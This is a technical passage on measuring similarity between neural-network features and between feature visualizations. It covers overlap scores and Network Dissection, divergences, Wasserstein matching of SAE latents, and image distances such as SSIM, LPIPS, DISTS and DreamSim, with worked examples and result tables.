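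For features that are active on shares *p* and *q* of the inputs, the corresponding chance level is approximately *pq*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*), which is 1/3 when each feature is active on half the inputs. These calculations also assume that unrelated features activate independently, which probably makes the chance level too low. For instance, two units with different meanings may both respond more to sharp, high-contrast photographs. The overlap between many pairs of features from the same layer gives a more realistic chance level.

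### Activation maps and Network Dissection

In image models, overlap scores usually apply to positions within images. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) made this common by comparing where units activate with regions that people had labelled. Its image collection, Broden, labels colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel.

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
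2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image by interpolation, and mark the pixels that reach the threshold.
4. For each concept, add up the intersections between the marked and labelled pixels over all images, add up the unions in the same way, and divide.

A unit counts as a detector of a concept if its score for that concept is above 0.04. If several concepts qualify, the unit is labeled with the highest-scoring one. Since every unit has its own activation threshold, multiplying a unit's activations by a constant does not change its scores.

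Step 4 gives images with large regions more weight than averaging the IoU of each image would. Suppose the intersection and union are 90 and 100 pixels in one image but 0 and 10 in another. The pooled score is 90/110, or 0.82, while the average of the two images is 0.45.

A cutoff of 0.04 is stricter than it seems because the marked pixels cover only about 0.5% of the images. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, the maximum score is 0.005/0.05 = 0.1, reached when all of a unit's marked pixels lie inside the labelled regions. If the concept covers 12.5%, the maximum equals the cutoff. The chance level for a concept with 5% coverage is about 0.005, so a unit at the cutoff scores roughly nine times as high as a random mask would. Bau and colleagues found that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not which networks had more of them.

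*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that labelled regions and unit activations match only to about 30%. The ceiling explains part of any such shortfall, so a low IoU alone does not show that a unit responds to the wrong thing. The paper's second objection, which changing the threshold cannot answer, is that overlap does not show whether the network uses the unit for the concept, or whether removing the unit would affect how the network handles the concept.

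Bau and colleagues asked human raters whether each label described most of 15 highlighted image patches, using only units that raters had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people, compared with 37% and 82% in the first layer. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor first-layer result to Broden having too few low-level colour and texture concepts. A unit that consistently detects something outside the label set still cannot score well.

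Overlap scores also depend on the layer's axes. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that last layer, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation preserves the layer's information and the cosine between any two directions in it, but the new units are mixtures of the old ones and activate in different places.

Later work uses the same procedure, sometimes with different thresholds. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) keeps the thresholds of 0.5% and 0.04. Lu and Perer (2022), in *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning*, mark the top 1% of activations instead. A radiologist draws a region on a breast scan, and the software highlights the units whose maps overlap it with an IoU above 0.2. Lu and Perer assume that units with similar meanings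 have similar activation maps on a given image, and they say the system has not yet been extensively evaluated.

To compare two units, one replaces the labelled region with the second unit's mask. The cutoffs for concepts do not apply here because both masks cover 0.5% of the positions, which makes the maximum score 1 and the chance level about 0.0025.

### Overlap without a threshold

With a threshold, an activation just below it counts for nothing and one just above it counts in full. Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, needed a smoother score because they wanted to train groups of filters to be active in the same regions, and training requires a quantity that changes gradually. They divide each activation map by its standard deviation, apply a learned scale and offset, and pass the result through a sigmoid function, which maps any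 number to a value between 0 and 1. The distance between two such maps $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ is

$$D(\psi_1, \psi_2) = \frac{2\sum|\psi_1 - \psi_2|}{\sum\psi_1 + \sum\psi_2 + \sum|\psi_1 - \psi_2|}$$

If all values are 0 or 1, this is exactly 1 − IoU. The sum of differences counts the positions in only one of the sets, and the denominator is twice the size of the union. For other non-negative values, the sum of two numbers is their maximum plus their minimum, and the difference is their maximum minus their minimum. Substituting these gives a simpler form:

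$$1 - D = \frac{\sum \min(\psi_1, \psi_2)}{\sum \max(\psi_1, \psi_2)}$$

In the running example, this soft IoU, computed directly from the activations, is 6/8 = 0.75 for A and B, 4/10 = 0.40 for A and C, and 3/11 = 0.27 for B and C. It separates all three pairs, which the ordinary IoU could not. However, it is sensitive to scale. Doubling all of A's activations lowers its soft IoU with B from 0.75 to 0.50, so the features need a common scale before comparison.

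The sigmoid also never reaches zero, so inactive positions add to both sums. Suppose two maps of 100 positions each have one peak with a value of 1, in different places, and values of 0.1 everywhere else. Their soft IoU is 10/11.8, or 0.85, even though the peaks don't overlap. Anyone using this distance to compare features should check its value for two unrelated maps.

Varshneya and colleagues tested their training method on images of coloured squares, circles and triangles, using a network trained only to detect whether a square was present. With their method, the network's second layer had detectors for 14 of the 15 colour and shape concepts, compared with 10 under ordinary weight decay. The method combines the overlap distance with two other training terms, so this result does not isolate the distance's contribution.

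### Divergences between activation patterns

Another way to keep the strengths is to divide each activation by the sum of the feature's activations. The results are non-negative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over the probe inputs, where each entry is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on that input. For the example features, the shares on inputs 1 to 3 are (3/7, 4/7, 0) for A, (4/7, 3/7, 0) for B and (0, 4/7, 3/7) for C. Like cosine similarity, this method removes the overall scale of the activations. It requires non-negative activations, so it doesn't work for SAEs without a ReLU or similar constraint.

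The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* from *P* to *Q* averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares, weighted by *P*:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the KL divergence from A to B is 0.059 bits. The divergence from A to C is infinite because A is active on input 1 and C is not. The divergence from C to A is also infinite because C is active on input 3 and A is not. Two sparse features nearly always have some input on which only one of them is active, so the KL divergence is infinite for most pairs.

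Adding a small constant to every activation makes the divergence finite, but its value then depends mostly on the constant. The divergence from A to C is 1.96 bits with a constant of 0.1, 4.95 bits with 0.001 and 9.22 bits with 0.000001. The KL divergence is also asymmetric. For a feature active only on input 2, the divergence to A is 0.81 bits, but the divergence from A to that feature is infinite. Like the one-sided share of active inputs, this asymmetry can show that one feature's active inputs are a subset of another's.

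The *Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence* avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

*M* is positive wherever *P* or *Q* is, so no ratio is infinite. The JS divergence is symmetric, and its square root is a metric. The divergence ranges from 0 to 1 bit, and equals 1 bit when the two features are never active together.

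For A and C, the average *M* has shares (3/14, 4/7, 3/14). A and C have equal shares on input 2, so it contributes nothing. On input 1, A's share is twice the average, so the logarithm is 1 and the divergence from A to *M* is 3/7. The same calculation for C on input 3 also gives 3/7, so the JS divergence, which is the mean of the two, is 3/7, or 0.429 bits. It is 0.015 bits for A and B and 0.507 bits for B and C, so the pairs rank from most to least similar in the same order as under cosine similarity.

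Cosine similarity and JS divergence can disagree when one activation is very large. Raising A's activation on input 2 from 4 to 40, as in the previous section, made C its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity. By JS divergence, B is still nearest, at 0.23 bits against 0.28 for C. The large activation dominates the dot product, but JS divergence uses its share of A's total activation, which cannot exceed 1, and C's activity on input 3 still increases its divergence from A.

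### Distributions over inputs and histograms of values

A histogram of activation values is another distribution, easily confused with the one above. It counts how often each value occurs, but doesn't record on which inputs. A, B and C each have one activation of 3, one of 4 and four of 0, so their histograms are identical and every divergence between those histograms is zero. A fourth feature, active only on inputs 5 and 6 with strengths 3 and 4, would also have the same histogram, even though it is never active on the same input as any of the others.

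Histograms of activation values can show whether two features are similarly sparse or heavy-tailed, but not whether they respond to the same inputs. If a paper reports a divergence between "activation distributions", the reader therefore needs to check whether the distributions are over inputs or over values.

### Wasserstein distance

IoU and the KL and JS divergences do not account for similarity between inputs. If one feature responds only to a photograph of a dog and another only to a second photograph of the same dog, their activations count as disjoint, as they would if the second photograph showed a truck. The same is true of positions within an image. Whether a patch of activation moves sideways by its own width or by ten times that, its IoU with the original is 0 and the JS divergence is 1 bit.

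The *Wasserstein distance* credits near misses. It treats one distribution as piles of earth and the other as holes, and finds the cheapest way to fill the holes. The user supplies a ground cost $c_{ij}$, the cost of moving one unit of probability from input *i* to input *j*. A transport plan $\pi$ gives the amount $\pi_{ij}$ that moves from each input to each other one, and the distance is the total cost of the best plan:

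$$W(P, Q) = \min_{\pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\, c_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j \pi_{ij} = P_i, \quad \sum_i \pi_{ij} = Q_j$$

If the cost is the ordinary distance between positions in an image, a patch that moves 3 pixels is at distance 3 from the original, and one that moves 30 is at distance 30.

In the running example, suppose first that any two different inputs are a distance of 1 apart. Turning A into B means moving 1/7 of the activation from input 2 to input 1, so the distance between A and B is 1/7, or 0.14. Turning A into C means moving 3/7 from input 1 to input 3, so the distance between A and C is 3/7, or 0.43. If inputs 1 and 3 are instead near-duplicate photographs only 0.1 apart, the distance between A and C drops to 0.04, and C becomes A's nearest neighbour.

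| Measure | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU of active inputs (similarity) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| IoU of top input only (similarity) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Soft IoU (similarity) | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| JS divergence over inputs, in bits (distance) | 0.015 | 0.429 | 0.507 |
| JS divergence of value histograms, in bits (distance) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wasserstein, all inputs equally far apart (distance) | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
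| Wasserstein, inputs 1 and 3 near-duplicates (distance) | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

The Wasserstein distance is therefore only as good as its ground cost, which defines how far apart two photographs or two passages of text are. Researchers have to choose this cost, and they usually compute it from another neural network's activations.

A measure's name does not always indicate which of its components matters most. *Foundation Models Boost Low-Level Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2024) tests three measures of image similarity that are named after the symmetric KL divergence, the JS divergence and the Wasserstein distance, but also include a weighted Euclidean distance. With activations from the vision model DINO, their Spearman correlations with human judgments on one large set of distorted images were 0.639, 0.638 and 0.641. The Euclidean distance alone reached 0.639, so the KL, JS and Wasserstein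 terms seem to have added almost nothing.

### Comparing features across layers by their contexts

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses the Wasserstein distance to compare SAE latents from different layers of a language model. Decoder directions from two layers lie in different activation spaces, but both layers process the same text, so one can compare where the two latents are active. The method matches a latent from a target layer with one from a source layer in five steps.

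1. Run the model on a large body of text and record its *hidden states*, the vectors of activations at each layer for each position in the text.
2. For each latent, keep the 500 positions with its highest activations.
3. Divide the activations at these positions by their sum, so that they become weights that add up to 1.
4. Represent every position by the target layer's hidden state there, even for latents from the source layer. Each latent is now a weighted cloud of points in a single space.
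5. Compute the Wasserstein distance between the clouds, with the Euclidean distance between hidden states as the ground cost, and choose the source latent at the smallest distance.

The transport plan here moves weight between the contexts of two latents, not between the latents of two dictionaries. The latents need not be active at any of the same positions. If one responds to "Paris" in some sentences and the other to "Paris" in different sentences, the hidden states may be close enough to make the distance small. Rescaling a latent's activations doesn't change the distance because step 3 removes the scale.

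Since computing the Wasserstein distance to every source latent would be slow, Cao and colleagues first compare the clouds' weighted averages, or centroids. They keep the 25 source latents with the nearest centroids and compute Wasserstein distances only for those, using a fast approximate algorithm. With a Euclidean cost, the distance between centroids cannot exceed the Wasserstein distance, which makes the shortcut easy to check. If the smallest Wasserstein distance found is less than the centroid distance of every latent left out, none of those latents could be closer.

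Cao and colleagues also prove a condition under which errors from limited text don't change the closest match. If every estimated distance is within ε of its true value, the estimated closest match is the true one as long as the true gap to the runner-up exceeds 2ε, because at worst the closest match's distance rises by ε and the runner-up's falls by ε. A match with a very small gap is therefore unreliable, even if its distance is small.

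#### The matching experiments

The experiments used the open language models GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, with 128,000 and 1.28 million text positions. For each of three pairs of layers in each model, Cao and colleagues randomly sampled 100 latents and matched them by four methods. Two methods use only the decoder vectors. One takes the cosine between them, and the other measures the Euclidean distance after scaling each vector by the latent's smallest positive activation. A third method, attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate how much one latent contributes to another.

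A language model wrote a caption for each latent from the text that activates it, then labeled the two captions in each match as similar, maybe similar or different. The table gives the percentage of matches labeled similar, averaged over five rounds of labeling.

| Model and layers | Wasserstein | Decoder cosine | Decoder distance | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 | 8.6 |
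| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 10.6 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 6.2 |
| Gemma, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 | 27.2 |
| Gemma, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| Gemma, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 11.6 |

Cao and colleagues also tried matching two distant layers by chaining decoder matches through the layers in between. In seven of eight comparisons, this did worse than matching the two layers directly.

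The advantage is large in Gemma and small in GPT-2. The published error bars, about two percentage points, come from repeating the judging, not from drawing new latents. With 100 latents, the sampling error of a percentage near 50 is about five points, so the two-point gap for GPT-2's neighbouring layers could easily be chance, while the gaps in Gemma are far too large for that. One possible reason for the difference is that the SAEs read different parts of the models. The GPT-2 SAEs read the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer, so directions may keep their meaning. The Gemma SAEs read the separate output of one component in each layer.

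The grading also somewhat favours the Wasserstein method. The captions come from the text that activates each latent, which is the same kind of evidence that this method uses for matching and that the decoder methods do not use. Cao and colleagues also run a test without captions, in which they replace the target latents with their matches inside the model and measure how well it still predicts text. The methods hardly differ on this test. In Gemma, the prediction losses for any one pair of layers lie within 0.0003 of each other, even when attribution patching, whose matches the judge mostly rejected, is included. For GPT-2's layers 5 and 11, matching by decoder distance gives a slightly better loss than the Wasserstein method (3.800 against 3.806). The test is probably too insensitive to show which method is better.

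A third experiment used latents that are easier to interpret. Cao and colleagues gave Gemma all 100 sums of two digits, such as "5 + 3 =", and recorded each latent's activation at the equals sign. When the activations are plotted in a ten-by-ten grid, a latent for "the first number is 5" fills a single row. Volunteers compared the grids for 100 target latents without knowing which method had produced each match, and they ranked the Wasserstein matches well above the others. All latents came from one layer, so their decoder vectors shared a space, and a mismatch between layers cannot explain why matches based on those vectors ranked lower. This is the best evidence that the contexts where a latent activates carry information about its role that its direction lacks, though the experiment covers only one narrow task.

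It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the Wasserstein distance itself. Cao and colleagues also tested a simpler method that compares only the centroids in the shared space. The full distance did better in most matching setups but not all. The centroid method must fail when one latent is active in two very different kinds of context and another in contexts halfway between them, because their centroids coincide but their Wasserstein distance is large. Such cases may not be common enough to matter much on average. In most setups, using more contexts per latent stopped improving the scores somewhere between 16 and 256 contexts.

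The same distance can group latents within a *circuit*, a graph of the latents that contribute to a particular output. Cao and colleagues joined the hidden states of all layers into one long vector per position, computed the distance between every pair of latents, and clustered the latents by distance. They divided each of 200 circuits, with 50 latents apiece, into five groups. A language model then captioned half of a group and used the caption to pick out the other half from unrelated latents. In Gemma, it succeeded 61.5% of the time with the distance-based groups, 60.2% with groups made by a language model, and 55.6% with groups from the better of the two decoder methods. In GPT-2, the figures were 68.1%, 65.7% and 66.6%.

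Cao and colleagues say the method's main limitation is its Euclidean ground cost, because straight-line distance may not reflect the structure of a model's hidden states. One very large coordinate can also dominate the result, as with cosine similarity, so two latents may look alike mainly because that coordinate takes similar values in their contexts.

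## Comparing two images: structural similarity and learned perceptual distances

Comparing two feature visualizations requires a distance between images. Engineers designed most such distances to evaluate compression and restoration, where one image is a damaged copy of the other and the two line up pixel by pixel. Two visualizations rarely line up, even if they show the same pattern, so some of the standard distances are unsuitable.

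### Pixel error

The simplest distance is the mean squared error (MSE), which averages the squared difference between corresponding pixels:

$$\text{MSE}(x, y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i)^2$$

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the mean squared error (MSE) on a logarithmic scale, as $10\log_{10}(1/\text{MSE})$ for pixel values between 0 and 1. A higher PSNR means a smaller error.

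Suppose the visualization of feature A shows black and white stripes, each two pixels wide. B's visualization shows the same stripes half a period to the right. A second visualization of A, made from different starting noise, shows them a quarter of a period to the right. C's visualization has finer stripes, one pixel wide. With 1 for white and 0 for black, each row of pixels repeats one of these patterns:

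| Image | Repeating pattern |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Second image of A | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| C | 1, 0, 1, 0 |

The MSE between A and B is 1, the largest possible value, because every pixel differs. Between A and C it is 0.5. A plain grey image with every pixel at 0.5 has an MSE of only 0.25 with A, so ranking by pixel error would make this patternless image A's nearest neighbour. *ChatVis* (2025), which describes a language-model agent for drawing scientific data, adds that slight differences in colour, like slight misalignment, produce pixel error between images that people see as similar.

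People also react very differently to errors of equal size. *JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) gives an example from TID2013, a collection of distorted photographs with human quality ratings. One photograph had almost the same PSNR with heavy JPEG compression (21.6 decibels) as with colour noise (21.3 decibels), but people rated the compressed version 1.66 and the noisy one 4.47, where higher is better.

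### The structural similarity index

The *structural similarity index* (SSIM), which Wang, Bovik and colleagues proposed in 2004, compares small windows instead of single pixels. It multiplies three terms:

$$\text{SSIM} = \underbrace{\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1}}_{\text{luminance}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y + c_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2}}_{\text{contrast}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{\sigma_{xy} + c_2/2}{\sigma_x\sigma_y + c_2/2}}_{\text{structure}}$$

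Here $\mu$ is the mean pixel value in a window, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance between the two windows. The small constants prevent division by zero in black or uniform windows. For pixel values from 0 to 1, they are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009. The score for a whole image is the average over windows at all positions, and identical images score 1.

Apart from its constant, the structure term is the Pearson correlation between the pixels of the two windows, so SSIM is sensitive to shifts. In a window that covers whole periods of the stripes, A and B both have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the luminance and contrast terms are 1. But every white pixel in A corresponds to a black one in B, so the correlation is −1 and the SSIM is −0.996, even though a viewer would see the same texture in both images. A copy of A shifted by a quarter of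 a period has a correlation of 0 with A and an SSIM of 0.002. The plain grey image scores 0.004, higher than either shifted copy.

Shifts of this kind are common in feature visualizations. Moving the whole pattern a few pixels hardly changes a convolutional channel's average activation, so where the pattern ends up depends largely on the starting noise. The random shifts that Olah and colleagues apply during optimization further reduce the effect of position on the objective. Bladon and Bent's face images would also get low SSIM scores, because their layout varied between starts.

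Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment*, measured how a small shift affects SSIM on LIVE, a collection of 779 distorted photographs with human ratings. SSIM normally has a Spearman correlation of 0.948 with these ratings. When Ding and colleagues shifted each undistorted original sideways by 5% before the comparison, the correlation fell to 0.171. They assumed, without collecting new ratings, that so small a shift would not change people's opinions. A variant of SSIM designed to tolerate small shifts reached only 0.207.

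SSIM is still useful for comparing layout. For example, it can show whether a small change to the network altered a visualization made from fixed starting noise.

### LPIPS

*Learned perceptual image patch similarity* (LPIPS) compares two images by their activations in a trained image classifier instead of by their pixels. Despite its name, it is a distance. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compute it as follows.

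1. Run both images through a trained network, such as AlexNet or the larger classifier VGG, and record the activation maps of several layers.
2. At each position in each layer, divide the vector of channel activations by its length.
3. Multiply each channel by a fixed, non-negative weight for that channel.
4. At each position, subtract one image's vector from the other's, square the differences and add them up over channels.
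5. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

$$d(x, y) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w} \left\lVert w_l \odot (\hat{x}^l_{hw} - \hat{y}^l_{hw}) \right\rVert^2$$

The hats mark activations after step 2, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the maps in layer *l*, and $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel. If all the weights are 1, the squared difference at each position is 2 − 2cos, where cos is the cosine similarity of the two activation vectors. LPIPS is then a sum of cosine comparisons between corresponding positions.

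Because of this correspondence, a shift can still increase the distance. Consider a toy network with one layer and two channels. The first has an activation of 1 where a pixel and its right-hand neighbour are both white, and 0.5 where both are grey. The second has an activation of 1 where one of the two is black and the other white. With weights of 1, the distances from A are these:

| Compared with A | MSE | SSIM | LPIPS, toy network | Squared difference of channel averages |
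|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (half a period away) | 1.00 | −0.996 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second image of A (a quarter of a period away) | 0.50 | 0.002 | 1.50 | 0 |
| C (finer stripes) | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Plain grey | 0.25 | 0.004 | 1.25 | 0.31 |

LPIPS handles the half-period shift fairly well because this shift only swaps black and white. The edges between stripes stay in place, and the second channel responds to an edge whichever side is white. A quarter-period shift moves every edge, and LPIPS then places the same texture farther from A than C's finer stripes. A real network has hundreds of channels and some layers with coarser maps, so a small shift usually matters less than it does here.

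Sjögren, Pihlgren and colleagues, in *Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, found both effects with three real classifiers. They drew simple test images by hand, altered them, and checked whether the altered copy was closer to the original than six plain-coloured images and one image of random noise were. They compared activations position by position, as LPIPS does, but without learned weights. Their distance passed the test for at least 10 of 11 black-and-white patterns with swapped colours. With every network, it failed for all five patterns moved to another part of the image. The moves were apparently large, since ordinary LPIPS is much less affected by a shift of 5%. In the experiment on LIVE, its correlation with human ratings was still 0.811 after such a shift.

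#### How Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights

The channel weights come from human judgments. People saw a 64 × 64 pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted copies, and chose the copy closer to the original. The distortions included blur, noise, compression, warping and artifacts from neural networks that process images. The training set has about 151,000 such triplets, with two human judgments for each.

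During training, LPIPS computes the distance from the original to each copy. A small auxiliary network takes the two distances and predicts which copy people chose. Gradient descent then adjusts the channel weights and the auxiliary network to improve this prediction, while the classifier stays fixed. Training resets any negative weight to zero, since a larger difference in a channel should not reduce the distance between two images. With AlexNet, about half of the 1,152 weights ended at zero, including 80% of those in the first layer.

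Five people judged each test triplet, and a distance's score is the average share of them who agreed with it. People often disagree, so an average person scores 73.9%. Pixel error scored 63.2%, SSIM 63.1%, and an untrained network 64.3%. AlexNet scored 68.9% with equal weights and 69.8% with weights fitted to human choices. Fitting helped even less on the outputs of real image-processing software, which were not in the training set, raising the score from 65.0% to 65.3%. The improvement over pixel error therefore comes mostly from what the classifier learned about photographs, and only slightly from the human choices.

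### Texture statistics and DISTS

As the last column of the table of stripes suggests, averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images can correct for shifts. When Sjögren and colleagues did this, the distance correctly matched all five moved patterns. It also agreed slightly better with human choices on Zhang and colleagues' photographic patches (69.6% with averaging and 68.9% without, using AlexNet). However, averaging gives a large background more influence. In another test, they compared an image of a small shape with two others, one with the same shape on a background of a different colour and one with a different shape on the original background. Depending on the network, the averaged distance was smaller for the image with the same shape in one to three of five cases, compared with three to five for the position-by-position distance.

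Averages also do not show which channels are active together. Suppose one channel responds to stripes and another to orange, and each is active over half of the image. The averages are the same for orange stripes on a plain grey background as for grey stripes next to a plain orange area. A *Gram matrix* distinguishes the two. Its entry for channels *i* and *j* is the average product of their activations over all *P* positions:

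$$G_{ij} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

If both activations are 1 wherever the channels are active, the Gram matrix entry for "stripes" and "orange" is 0.5 in the first image and 0 in the second. The distance is the sum of squared differences between the two images' Gram matrices, usually over several layers. Shuffling the positions in every activation map in the same way does not change the matrix, but each activation depends on a neighbourhood of pixels, so the distance still reflects local structure.

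Gatys, Ecker and Bethge introduced this comparison in 2015 to synthesize textures. They optimized an image until its Gram matrices matched those of a photograph. The evidence for the comparison comes mostly from this kind of synthesis. If the result looks like the original texture, the matrices must contain most of what people notice. The human studies covered here do not report how well a Gram distance predicts people's ratings.

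The standard Gram statistics also barely constrain fine detail. Zhao and Simoncelli (2026), in *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion*, searched for images that match a texture's Gram statistics but differ as much as possible according to their own texture model, and high-frequency noise dominated the results. Basic activation maximization produces the same type of noise, so a Gram distance may fail to separate a clean visualization from a noisy one.

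*Deep image structure and texture similarity* (DISTS), by Ding and colleagues, combines both approaches. It takes activation maps from five layers of a modified VGG and adds the image itself as a further stage, so that two different images cannot have a distance of zero. For each pair of maps *x* and *y*, a texture term compares the means over the whole map and a structure term compares the maps position by position:

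$$l = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1}, \qquad s = \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + c_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2}, \qquad D = 1 - \sum_k (\alpha_k l_k + \beta_k s_k)$$

The index *k* runs over all maps, and the weights α and β add up to 1. The formulas come from SSIM, with contrast and structure merged into one term, but DISTS applies them once to each whole map instead of to small windows. For the stripes of A and B, the texture term for the raw image is 1 and the structure term is close to −1, so how well DISTS tolerates shifts depends on the relative sizes of α and β.

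Ding and colleagues fitted the weights to predict human ratings of about 10,000 distorted photographs, made from 81 originals. They also used 5,640 texture photographs to fit the weights so that two crops of the same texture would have a small distance. They note that the measure tolerates resampled textures only if the texture weights sum to more than the structure weights.

Changing a version of LPIPS one part at a time showed which changes mattered. On a set of textures, replacing squared differences with the whole-map terms raised the Spearman correlation with human rankings from 0.41 to 0.80. Training on texture crops then raised it to 0.91.

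### DreamSim

Two images can share a subject and a composition without sharing textures. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) is a distance designed to measure this kind of similarity. It passes each image through three vision models, DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP (an open-source version of CLIP), and joins the single vector from each model end to end. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their joined vectors.

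Fu and colleagues generated the training data with Stable Diffusion, in triplets of images from the same category, such as a type of flower or food. The images varied in pose, viewpoint, colour, number of objects and layout. People then chose which of two images was more similar to the third. Fu and colleagues started with 100,000 triplets and collected choices in ten rounds, dropping triplets on which people disagreed, which left 20,019 triplets with about seven unanimous votes each. Training adjusted under 1% of the models' parameters so that the image people chose would be closer to the third than the other was, by a margin of 0.05.

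DreamSim agreed with people on 96.2% of about 2,000 held-out triplets. The three models reached 90.8% without this training, so most of the agreement was present before it, as with LPIPS. The scores are high partly because Fu and colleagues kept only triplets on which everyone agreed. They are not comparable with scores on Zhang and colleagues' patches, where an average person gets 73.9%.

Fu and colleagues also removed different properties from the images to see which affected DreamSim's choices. Mirroring the reference image had the least effect. Removing colour, shading or structure had a larger effect, and replacing the foreground with noise changed more choices than replacing the background. Compared with LPIPS and DISTS, DreamSim depends more on the objects in an image and less on its overall colours.

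### Agreement with people on different kinds of images

The next table summarizes the main tests. The last column is the test on Stable Diffusion images, and the others are from Ding and colleagues. The texture column comes from their own experiment, in which ten people ranked 15 altered versions of each of ten textures. Seven versions were distorted, four were synthetic, and four were new crops from the original texture. Correlations are Spearman correlations.

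| Distance | Photographic patches, % agreement | TID2013, correlation | LIVE after a 5% shift, correlation | Textures, correlation | Stable Diffusion images, % agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 63.3 | 0.69 | 0.16 | – | 57.1 |
| SSIM | 64.0 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 57.3 |
| LPIPS | 69.2 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 70.7 |
| DISTS | 68.9 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 86.0 |
| DreamSim | – | – | – | – | 96.2 |

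The gap between LPIPS and DISTS is small on photographic patches but very large on textures. Ding and colleagues designed the texture test themselves, and its new crops resemble the pairs they used to train DISTS, so its score of 0.91 may be somewhat too high. DISTS also did best on other researchers' collection of synthetic textures, scoring 0.92 against 0.66 for LPIPS.

LPIPS does much better when the task is only to tell different textures apart. Ding and colleagues cut nine patches from each of 112 texture photographs and assigned each test patch to a texture by its nearest neighbours. LPIPS classified 96.0% of the test patches correctly, DISTS 99.5% and SSIM 39.7%. LPIPS is weak at comparing different kinds of change. It tends to rate a new crop of the same grass as a larger change than visible compression damage, while people rate the compression damage as larger.

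The correlations also depend on the set-up. For LPIPS on TID2013, Ding and colleagues report a correlation of 0.67, Saini and colleagues 0.76, and Fu and colleagues 0.84. Image size is one possible reason. When Saini and colleagues enlarged the images from 256 to 512 pixels, the correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.66 for LPIPS and from 0.82 to 0.72 for DISTS. Comparisons of visualizations should therefore keep the image size and the version of the network fixed, and report both.

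These distances date from 2004 to 2023, and newer ones outperform them on standard photographic tests. Saini and colleagues' *Jacobian Lens Distance* sets its weights without human ratings. It compares early activations of the vision model DINOv2 along only the 64 of 384 directions that most affect the model's output. Like the causal cosine for SAE latents, it measures directions by their effect on later computation. On TID2013, restricting the comparison to these directions raised the correlation from 0.78 to 0.85. But the method assumes that the two images are aligned, so its results on photographs are weak evidence of how well it would compare two visualizations with different layouts.

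### From photographs to optimized images

The main objection to using any of these distances on feature visualizations is that researchers calibrated them on other kinds of images. The training images were distorted photographs for LPIPS, distorted photographs and photographed textures for DISTS, and generated images that mostly look like photographs for DreamSim. A feature visualization may have unnatural colours, no clear object and the same fragment repeated across the image. None of the studies discussed here included human judgements of feature visualizations, and a direct test may not exist yet.

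Evidence from other unusual images is mixed. *Rethinking Perceptual Similarity for Remote Sensing* (2026) describes a test in which PSNR and SSIM matched 11,524 human choices between satellite images at a rate close to chance. *CLPIPS* (2026) cites a finding that existing measures agree only moderately with how people rank AI-generated images by similarity. DreamSim did better than its competitors at finding a sketch that matches a photograph. When it searched for a photograph that matches a sketch, the sketch's white background sometimes led it to photographs with pale backgrounds instead of the right object. Visualizations made with the same recipe often share a background colour or palette, which could make unrelated features look alike.

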